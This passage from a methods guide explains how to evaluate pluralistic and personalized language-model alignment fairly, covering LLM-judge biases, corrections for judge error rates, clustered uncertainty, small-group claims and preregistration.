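The team can use a metric that somebody else chose, either by adopting one from a competing paper or by asking an outside researcher to pick one before any testing. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) offers one candidate, a framework that splits real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. The outside metric still has to measure what the method claims to improve. On the questions that OvertonBench shares with a test of political slant, models with higher OvertonScores tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 across seven models). Someone who used the slant test to check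 an Overton claim could therefore reject a method that works.

The choice of questions needs the same care. In OvertonBench's human ratings, o4-mini ranked first on the political questions but last, by the weighted score, on questions about everyday life and values.

Collecting human ratings on a subset of 20 questions, with 60 people per question, would take 400 participants answering three questions each. At OvertonBench's rate of $13 an hour, and assuming 20 minutes per person, wages would come to about $1,700. A sample of this size is enough to compare a few finalists, but probably not to separate methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

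### When a new aim needs a new metric

A team might object that if researchers could use only established metrics, they could never show progress on an aim that those metrics overlook. For example, someone who uses a planning chatbot to understand the dispute over car-free streets may want every position stated clearly, whether or not each camp would feel represented by the reply. For that purpose, checking whether a position appears is a reasonable test, and perhaps a better one than OvertonBench's.

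The objection is sound, but a new metric needs evidence of its own. It is much more credible if the team does the following:

- It explains why the old metric is wrong for the aim, using examples that don't involve its own method, and fixes the new definition before scoring the final models.
- It scores every method under both definitions, so that readers can see which rankings depend on the change.
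- It checks the metric against people. For the adjusted judge, participants could read a few hundred answers and say whether their own opinion appears in each.
- It keeps the reward's references and scoring model out of the metric.
- It scores some deliberately bad answers, such as thirty one-line positions of which half are invented. If these do well, the metric needs more work before anyone uses it to compare methods.

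Developing the metric separately from any method avoids much of the problem. Poole-Dayan writes that about eight months into the project, the team realised that its analyses were related to Overton pluralism but didn't measure it. They worked out a new definition, redesigned the study and collected new ratings. Changing the definition so late could have looked suspicious in a paper that also proposed a training method, but the team was comparing eight models built by other people.

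## Testing human and machine judges for bias

Even when a metric played no part in training, a comparison using it can give the wrong result if the judge favours one method. An LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks other models' answers, may do so because it generated some of the training data, because it prefers a certain style or length, or because it misjudges what a particular resident would want. Human judges have some of the same problems. Errors that favour one method can make it appear better when the two are tied, whereas errors that affect both equally mostly make differences harder to detect.

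### Preference leakage

Many teams use a strong language model to write training examples and then use the same model, or a closely related one, as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested three ways the data-writing model and the judge can be related: they are the same model, one inherits from the other through training, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

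In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other on 1,305 general questions. The researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-14B.

The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If each copy won 50% of comparisons on average across the two judges, a score of 23.6% would mean that each teacher gave its own copy about 62% of the wins (50 × 1.236).

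| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B copies | Qwen2.5-14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Because the score measures a gap between two judges, it can't show which of them is biased. All the large scores involve Gemini. The scores near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama don't favour their own copies, or that they have similar preferences and favour each other's copies too. A judge from another company is therefore not necessarily independent.

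The bias shrank as the relationship became more distant. These scores are for the Mistral copies, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, 5.2% with DPO on the teacher's choices, and −2.7% with the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples. A method fine-tuned on text from GPT-4o will therefore probably have an unfair advantage over a prompted baseline when GPT-4o is the judge. Leakage was also worse on subjective questions than on mathematics, which is a concern for pluralistic alignment, where few questions have a single right answer.

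The judges could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases, so the students had picked up their teachers' habits. When Li and colleagues rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini (with a newer Gemini model as judge) fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

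### Judges that rank their own answers higher

A judge can also favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered every question as a specialist, then ranked all eight answers in random order with the names hidden. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

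All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures overstate the bias because the other seven judges, used for comparison, each move their own answer up and so push the rest down. Multiplying the average by 7/8 roughly corrects for this and gives a bias of about 1.07 positions relative to an impartial judge.

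Counting how often each judge ranked its own answers above competing ones would have been a misleading measure of bias, because the count also depends on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first. Its bias, meaning how much higher it placed its own answers than the other judges did, was 0.97 positions. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing ones, yet its bias was 0.73 positions.

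Hiding the models' names made almost no difference to the bias. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it either. The most likely explanation is that a model writes answers with the same qualities it rewards as a judge. The physicians' blinded review is still incomplete, so the study can't show whose rankings are closest to theirs.

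This bias could help or hurt a pluralistic method. If the judge is the same model that runs the prompted baseline, it may give the baseline higher scores than the newly trained method because the baseline's style is more familiar.

### Order and length effects

LLM judges often change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this on 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When the answers all came from one model, and so were similar in quality, the figures rose to 25% and 44%. A comparison between a good method and a well-built baseline is more like the second case. Some of the inconsistency comes from randomness in the judge's output, and newer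 judges may do better.

Suppose two methods are tied and a judge picks whichever answer comes first, regardless of quality, in 25% of pairs. If the new method always comes first, it wins those 25% and half of the remaining 75%, or 62.5% in total. Randomizing the order brings its expected win rate back to 50%. Showing the judge every pair in both orders does too, and also shows how often the judge is unreliable.

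Randomization can't remove judges' preference for longer answers. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. Longer answers may have ranked higher partly because they were better, but Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long responses still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions. The equal word limits recommended for metrics in the previous section are also the simplest protection here.

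### Misreading what a person would want

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, tested whether judges notice when an accurate, well-written answer is wrong for the person who asked. They created 403 artificial conversation histories, each ending in a request with two candidate answers, one containing a planned mistake. The judge reads one answer at a time and decides whether it uses the history properly, ignores something that applies, or uses something that doesn't.

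Suppose a resident has mentioned that she uses a wheelchair. A reply is under-personalized if it gives her directions to the market that include a flight of steps, and over-personalized if it brings up step-free access when she asks about her tax return.

The researchers compared the judges with two human annotators on 100 of the scenarios. The table shows the annotators' average and the results for Kimi K2.5, which caught the most errors of the four judges with published results. The public version of the paper leaves out Claude Opus 4.6's scores.

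| | People | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-personalized answers caught (36 cases) | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| Over-personalized answers caught (40 cases) | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Outdated or badly weighted information caught (24 cases) | 81.3% | 70.8% |
| Good answers wrongly flagged (100 cases) | 5.5% | 26.0% |

The 63.9% comes from 23 of 36 cases, so the judge's true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. People were still significantly better than every published judge on these cases. They were worse than Kimi K2.5 at catching over-personalization, although Kimi also flagged a quarter of the good answers.

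A pooled model's most common mistake will be neglecting the user's preferences, so a judge that overlooks this under-personalization makes the pooled baseline look better than it is.

Judges picked the right answer in 89.0% of pairs when they compared the two answers directly. When they scored each answer separately, they gave the right one a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history made little difference.

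Describing the user to the judge isn't a dependable solution. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that judges given a persona agreed with people's own choices at low and inconsistent rates. Agreement rose above 80% when the judge reported high certainty, but keeping only those cases may exclude people with unusual tastes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that giving chat-trained judges a demographic profile has little effect on average, and that the effect differs between groups. Judges' default responses may also be closer to some groups' views than to others'. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models' judgments of what is legally reasonable resembled those of older, white, male and more educated respondents.

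### How a biased judge turns a tie into a win

Suppose residents prefer the new method's reply in exactly half of all comparisons. The LLM judge picks the new method in 85% of the cases where residents prefer it, and in 30% of the cases where they prefer the baseline. The observed win rate is then

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 57.5%.

With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a paper could report this tie as a significant win. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would only make the wrong result look more certain.

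If we know the judge's error rates, we can work backwards. Let w be the true win rate, s the chance that the judge picks the new method when it is better, and f the chance that it picks the new method when it is worse. The observed win rate p is

p = w × s + (1 − w) × f = f + w × (s − f),

and solving for w gives

w = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.575 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.50.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges.

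The false lead comes from the difference between the judge's two error rates. Here the judge wrongly picks the new method 30% of the time and the baseline 15% of the time, so when the methods are tied, the false lead is half the difference, or 7.5 points. If both error rates were 15%, a tie would still appear as 50%, but a true win rate of 60% would appear as 57%. A reported win rate of about 57% could therefore mean that the new method is better and the judge's errors shrank its lead, or that the methods are tied and the judge favors the new one.

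The invented figures are realistic. With GPT-4 as the judge, Li and colleagues measured the same difference at 17.8 points, enough to turn a tie into a 59% win rate. They used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a related model such as Vicuna. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce the difference, although rewriting had lowered the leakage score in the other test. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

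### Why the error rates must come from this comparison

Suppose the team skips the human labels and relies on a published claim that the judge is right 85% of the time. It would set f to 0.15 and calculate (0.575 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 60.7%, so the correction would make the false win bigger.

The same thing can happen with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, so the true difference between the models could be calculated. Mistral Large graded each model's answers.

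| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| True labels adjusted with the judge's verdicts | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The value of s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Statistical correction can't make up for a judge this poor. Using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only the last method gave the right direction, but it overstated the lead.

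The team therefore needs human labels for a random sample of the cases in its own comparison, with the same two methods, questions and groups of residents. Each label should be one resident's choice. Lee and colleagues' formula assumes that people agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. If the rule is a majority vote, the corrected figure leaves out the minority's choices and shows only how often the majority prefers the new method.

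Once the team has these labels, it may not need the correction. With 400 labels and a true tie, the human win rate alone has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the team uses the same labels only to correct the judge in the example, the standard error is 3.7 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. At a tie, a judge with equal error rates has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to have a smaller standard error than the human win rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was that accurate, although GPT-4.1-mini reached that level on an easier benchmark.

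A better approach, the one in the table's last row, starts from the human result and uses the judge for a small adjustment:

estimate = human win rate on labelled cases + λ × (judge's win rate on the other cases − judge's win rate on labelled cases).

Suppose the new method's win rate is 52% according to the human labels, and 59% on the labelled cases and 57.5% on the unlabelled cases according to the judge. The labelled cases were slightly favourable to the new method, so the estimate should come down. With this judge the best value of λ is about 0.56, and the estimate is 52 + 0.56 × (57.5 − 59) = 51.2%. Given plenty of unlabelled cases, this estimate from 400 human labels is about as precise as one from 580 human labels without the judge.

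### Human judges need controls too

Raters shouldn't know which method wrote a reply, and the order of replies should be random for each rater and each pair. Format can reveal the method even when the names are removed. OP-GRPO, for example, lists perspectives under headings, and most raters will recognise its fourth reply after seeing three. The team can put all replies in a common format, then ask raters at the end to guess which replies came from the same system. The blinding has failed if they do much better than chance.

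People who check an LLM judge shouldn't know its verdict either. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) followed this rule and found 98.8% agreement with the judge on 720 items. But the study used one annotator, who sorted responses into three fairly clear categories, so the figure doesn't show how well a judge predicts tastes.

Some papers use their own authors as raters. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two authors labelled 150 responses to check a judge that detects stereotypes. This is reasonable when the label has a written definition. But authors would be poor judges of whether their own method gives better answers than a competitor's, because they know which result they want and may recognise their system's style.

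Raters also can't reliably speak for groups they don't belong to, as the section on reference groups explained. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) validated its judge with nine computer science graduate students, who read users' profiles and chose the more personalized response. The students made 419 judgments, and the judge agreed with their majority vote in 90.14% of cases. This shows that the judge and the students interpret profiles similarly, but it doesn't show that the users would agree with them. Outsiders are more useful in a test like PersEvalBench, where the right answer follows from preferences the user has stated.

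Blinded members of the right group will still disagree. In the order test by Feng, Wang and colleagues, human verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include differences in taste as well as mistakes. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed on 92% of comparisons of a single attribute but on only 62% of overall winners, which suggests that people often notice the same things but care about them to different degrees. These differences in priorities are part of what pluralism researchers are trying to measure, and removing raters who differ from the majority would erase them from the data.

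### A procedure for validating a judge

1. List every model that wrote training data, personas or simulated preferences for any of the methods, and every model the methods run on. Exclude those models and their families as judges. Use at least two judges from different families and report each one's result. A panel helps only a little with consistency, and it can't cancel a bias that all its members share, such as a taste for long answers.
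2. Fix the judge's prompt before scoring, for the reasons given in the previous section.
3. Ask members of each group named in the claim to choose between the two methods' replies, blind and in random order. Give some pairs to the same person twice.
4. Run the judge on every pair in both orders, count a reversal as a tie, and report how often it happens.
5. Calculate agreement and both error rates within each group. If a judge agrees with 88% of choices by residents without cars and 60% of choices by car owners, a sample with 70% of the first group shows a respectable 80% overall.
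6. Check the judge at the level of the claim. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between judges and people ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single responses, but agreement was much better for each model's average. A judge like that might rank models adequately and still be useless for predicting what one resident wants.
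7. State in advance what result would disqualify the judge.

Group differences of the kind in step 5 do occur. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) broke down agreement by the group that the hate speech targeted. For the suitability of replies to hate speech against women, agreement with human annotators was worse than chance in all three test settings. (The groups are the targets, so this isn't evidence about how well the judge matches women's own ratings.)

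Agreement between human annotators is a sensible basis for the threshold in step 7. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. A team could reject any judge whose agreement with annotators is more than 5 percentage points below the annotators' agreement with each other in any group. For personalization, the threshold should be based on how often people repeat their own choices, because two people can disagree without either being wrong.

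The team should also reject a judge whose bias could produce the claimed lead by itself. If the paper claims a 55% win rate, a 10-point difference between the judge's two error rates could produce that result even if the methods were tied. In the earlier example, with 400 labels split evenly between the methods, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the team could rule out a 10-point bias only if the measured difference was below 2 points. Small claimed leads therefore need more labels.

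### When human judgments cost too much

Feng, Wang and colleagues estimate that 19,500 comparisons of long answers would cost about $82,000 with human experts and less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Even if the human figure is several times too high, no team could afford to have residents score every setting of every baseline during tuning. An LLM judge can score them instead, and its errors matter less during tuning if people make the final comparison. Every method should be tuned with the same judge.

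An LLM judge can also be accurate enough to confirm a large difference. In the example, a tie produces a raw win rate of 57.5%, and a raw rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of about 91%. The team would need only a rough check of the error rates, perhaps from 100 human choices, whereas confirming a lead of 2 points would take thousands.

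## Measuring uncertainty and fixing the analysis in advance

Once residents have chosen between two methods' replies, the team has to work out how much of the difference could be luck. Suppose 50 residents each compare 40 pairs of replies about the streets plan, and the new method wins half of the 2,000 comparisons. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) = 0.022,

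or 2.2 points. This is too small, because the formula assumes that all 2,000 ratings are independent. A resident who likes short answers will keep choosing whichever method writes them, so her first ten ratings partly predict the other thirty.

### How much information 2,000 ratings contain

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between people. At 0, two ratings by one person are no more alike than ratings by two strangers. At 1, each person always gives the same rating. The statistician Leslie Kish used it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. With m ratings per person,

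design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 2,000 ratings are then only as informative as about 408 independent ones (2,000 / 4.9), and the margin of error is 4.9 points instead of 2.2. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, shows that the multiplier of 1.96 must also account for the number of people. It rises to only 2.01 with 50 residents, but to 2.26 with 10.

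Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

A correlation of 0.1 is modest for preferences. At a 50% win rate, it means residents' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If half the residents chose the new method 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the correlation would be 0.36 and the margin would be 8.5 points. The correction is therefore largest where people disagree most, which is where researchers test pluralistic methods.

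Recruiting more people helps much more than asking the same people more questions. These figures again assume a correlation of 0.1.

| Residents | Comparisons each | Total | Worth, in independent ratings | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 408 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 489 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.2 |

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how unstable model rankings can be with very few annotators. Three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, and differences between models for 0.7%. Leaving out one annotator changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last.

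Adding annotators doesn't remove an error that they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' judgments in the same direction. The hypothesis is untested, but recording when each rating took place would let a team look for such shifts.

### Paired comparisons and resampling

Clustering can also work in a team's favour. If both methods serve the same residents, the team can compare their scores person by person, which removes much of the variation between people. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

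√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the two methods' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. Miller applies the formula to questions, but it works equally well with one average score per resident.

Suppose a new method predicts 71% of residents' choices and a baseline predicts 68%. Across 50 residents, each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, so each average has a standard error of 1.41. If the team ignores the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 2.0, and the 95% interval for the 3-point lead runs from about −1 to 7. But some residents are easier for both methods to predict, so the two methods' accuracies are correlated. If that correlation, r, is 0.8, a paired analysis reduces the standard error to 0.89, and the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8, which excludes zero.

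A bootstrap is a more flexible way to get an interval, because it also works for complicated scores such as Nash welfare. It repeats the analysis on random samples of the team's own data:

1. Draw 50 residents at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each drawn resident's ratings, for both methods.
3. Draw training runs in the same way. Each run starts from a different seed, the number that sets its random choices.
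4. Recalculate the difference between the methods.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If every resident judged the same questions, the team should resample the questions too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a procedure that draws items and raters separately. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can resample whole clusters, so this takes little extra work.

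The third step is unreliable with only a few runs, because resampling three seeds can produce only ten distinct samples. Romanova and colleagues therefore also calculated intervals from the three runs' averages. For one small advantage, the bootstrap interval excluded zero but the interval from this second method included it. With the second method, going from three runs to five roughly halves the margin of error if the variation between runs stays the same. Training isn't exactly repeatable even with a fixed seed, and accuracy changed by one point when they repeated one run with the same seed.

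Many published margins of error are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes a useful check that compares two samples from the same model. If a team's analysis often finds a significant difference between two samples from its baseline, its error bars are wrong.

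### What ten people can show about a minority

Suppose 10 of the 50 residents have limited mobility, and the new method wins 45% of their 400 comparisons. With the same correlation of 0.1, the margin is 12.5 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 58%. The method might serve this group much worse than the baseline or noticeably better. A paper could report "no significant harm" to the group and be technically correct, but the data could have detected only very serious harm.

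Looking for the worst-off group makes this harder because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance, just as the best of several tuning trials is high partly by chance. The table shows the expected lowest win rate when every group's true rate is 55%.

| Number of groups | 10 residents per group | 40 residents per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 48.6% | 51.8% |
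| 10 | 46.5% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 44.7% | 49.9% |

With ten groups of ten users, a method that every group prefers will typically appear to lose in one of them by chance. A bootstrap doesn't correct this, because resampling adds more noise to the group scores before the minimum is taken. It is better to identify the lowest-scoring group with validation users and then measure that group's score with new users. The new score has no downward bias, although the chosen group may not truly be the worst off.

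The same problem affects claims about individuals. In Romanova and colleagues' study, which had only about five test items per user, a tenth of the users seemed to account for about half the effect of swapping histories. When the researchers shuffled the items so that every user had the same underlying effect, a standard measure of concentration was still 0.758, compared with 0.761 in the real data.

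Partial pooling reduces the noise by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average, and it moves small groups the most:

estimate = w × group's win rate + (1 − w) × overall win rate,

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true win rates, and SE is the standard error of this group's win rate. Suppose the overall rate is 55%, the group's is 45% and τ is 4 points. With 10 residents, SE is 5.5 points, w is 0.35 and the estimate is 51.5%. With 40 residents, SE is 2.8 points and the estimate is 48.2%.

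Pooling usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it is risky for pluralism because if residents with limited mobility really dislike the new method, pooling makes them look more like everyone else. A paper should therefore print the raw and pooled figures side by side. The data also need to include enough groups to estimate τ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that in models of this kind, a single variance is only an approximation when some clusters are more internally alike than others.

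The minimum size for a group depends on the smallest difference the team needs to detect. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a team needs about 2.63 / δ² independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by δ. Detecting a 55% win rate therefore takes 1,052 judgments. With a design effect of 4.9, that rises to about 5,150, or 129 people making 40 judgments each, in every group the team makes a claim about. Smaller groups can still appear in the results table, marked as too small to support a conclusion.

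Lee also warns that an inconclusive result often means there were too few judgments, and isn't evidence that two models are equal. To claim that a method leaves no group worse off, a team must decide how large a loss it would tolerate and show that every group's interval rules out a larger loss. A team that searches many groups for one that benefits should correct for the number of tests. *evalci* includes Holm's correction, which for 12 groups requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004.

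The usual formula for a confidence interval is also inaccurate in small samples when the share being measured, such as the share of replies a group finds acceptable, is near 0% or 100%. Anglin gives the example of 88% in 30 cases, where the usual interval is 76% to nearly 100% and the more reliable Wilson interval is 72% to 96%.

### How far defensible choices can move a ranking

Error bars describe the uncertainty within one analysis, but a team could often have chosen a different analysis. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much this matters. They took a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets and repeated the ranking with every combination of

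- 9 selections of datasets
- 2 performance measures
- 4 ways of filling in scores where a method had failed to run
- 4 ways of combining scores across datasets.

This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, got as high as third. Ten methods came last or nearly last in at least one ranking.

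Only someone intending to cheat would try all 288 combinations, so the researchers also simulated a more ordinary process. For each method, they went through the four choices one at a time and kept whichever option gave it the best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from the full 288 combinations this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes from the original settings. The performance measure and the datasets mattered most, and rankings varied more when there were fewer datasets.

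Nießl and colleagues accept that one benchmark can't show how common this is. Many of the differences between methods were small, and ranks exaggerate small differences, so statistical tests might have shown that most of the changes in rank were within the noise. Even so, such changes are a serious problem for papers whose main result is that their method ranked first.

Pluralistic evaluation adds choices that this benchmark didn't have. A team could reasonably group residents by car ownership, age, district or political party. It could report any of three welfare criteria, use any of three judges and give the baseline any of five prompts. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 possible results before anyone chooses a dataset or a metric. If a new method and the baseline were equally good, 20 independent analyses would show at least one significant win for the new method 40% of the time. The 180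 analyses share data, so that figure doesn't apply to them directly, but a team that can choose among them will find a false win far more often than its error bars imply.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows that the same flexibility can reverse a conclusion about language models. The experiment tested anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models with matching results from different companies and presented the agreement as a robustness check.

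### What to register before the run

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. A plan for the streets comparison could fit in a short table.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary claim | Car owners and residents without cars both prefer the new method's replies to the best prompt's |
| Reference group | 130 adults from each group, recruited in the city, making 40 blind comparisons each |
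| Primary score | The average of residents' personal win rates, separately for each group |
| Baselines | The best prompt, with the same past choices (primary); a pooled model and no instruction (secondary) |
| Tuning budget | 20 trials per method, on residents who take no part in the test |
| Exclusions | Residents who complete fewer than 20 comparisons; a refusal or unreadable reply counts as a loss |
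| Support for the claim | The 95% interval lies above 50% in both groups |
| Evidence against it | The interval lies below 55%, the smallest win rate that would matter, in either group |

With 130 people per group, the margin is about 3 points, so a result can't satisfy both of the last two rows. Results that satisfy neither are inconclusive. If the true win rate is 55% in both groups, the chance of success is about 90% in each group and 81% in both. Variation between training runs lowers these chances somewhat.

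The plan should also list what the team has already tried. Otherwise researchers can explore freely, find the version that works and register only that, which is a common objection to preregistration. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tested beforehand. People can lie about this, but collecting new ratings after registration gives some protection, because nobody can tune a method to judgments that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies the same idea to models by registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

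Horton and colleagues, economists who simulate people with language models, also doubt the value of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro, who quotes them, replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search, which seems right. In pluralistic alignment the human ratings are expensive anyway, so writing a one-page plan adds little to the total cost.

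It helps to write down in advance what the paper will say if a prediction fails. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fixed the direction and size of 13 expected results, along with replacement text for each possible failure, and then ran the test data once. Nine of the 13 results came out as specified.

A check that the experiment ran as intended is also useful. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered study of speech transcription, includes an audit of whether the added context reached the system. For personalization, the equivalent is to confirm from the logs that each resident's history was in the prompt. Otherwise a software error could look like evidence that histories don't help.

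Analyses in the plan are confirmatory, and readers can interpret their intervals as reported. All other analyses are exploratory. If the team notices after the test that the new method does especially well with older car owners, the paper should report this as exploratory, and a later study can test it on new people. Changes to the plan are acceptable if the paper lists and explains them. When no single choice is clearly right, the team can register several, such as three judges and two groupings, and commit to publishing every result.

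### A one-page table for reviewers

Authors could fill in the middle column and attach the table to the paper. An entry in the last column is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the comparison was unfair.

| Item | What to report | Reason to ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Form of pluralism or personalization, main rival, smallest gain that matters | The claim covers people or tasks that the test didn't |
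| Reference group | Who judged, how many people per group, exclusions, weights | Only the number of ratings appears |
| Summary score | Primary criterion, and every group's score | The only criterion is the one the new method was trained on |
| Baselines | No instruction, best prompt, pooled model; full prompts | The prompt does worse than no instruction |
| User information | What each method had in training and at test time | One method had histories and the other a label |
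| Budgets | Judgments, training compute, tokens per answer | Many model calls against one |
| Tuning | Trials, ranges and chosen settings for each method | Only the baselines ran with default settings |
| Metric | Its relation to the training objective; one outside metric | The authors changed a published metric and omit the original score |
| Judges | Models, prompt, and both error rates in each group | A judge is related to one of the methods |
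| Uncertainty | Paired difference with its 95% interval; users, ratings per user, training runs | The interval treats ratings as independent |
| Small groups | Raw and pooled scores, and the minimum size for a claim | The worst-off group has ten members |
| Registration | Link and date, earlier trials, changes to the plan | Exploratory results appear as predictions |
| Data | Each person's scores, under an anonymous identifier | Only averages are available |
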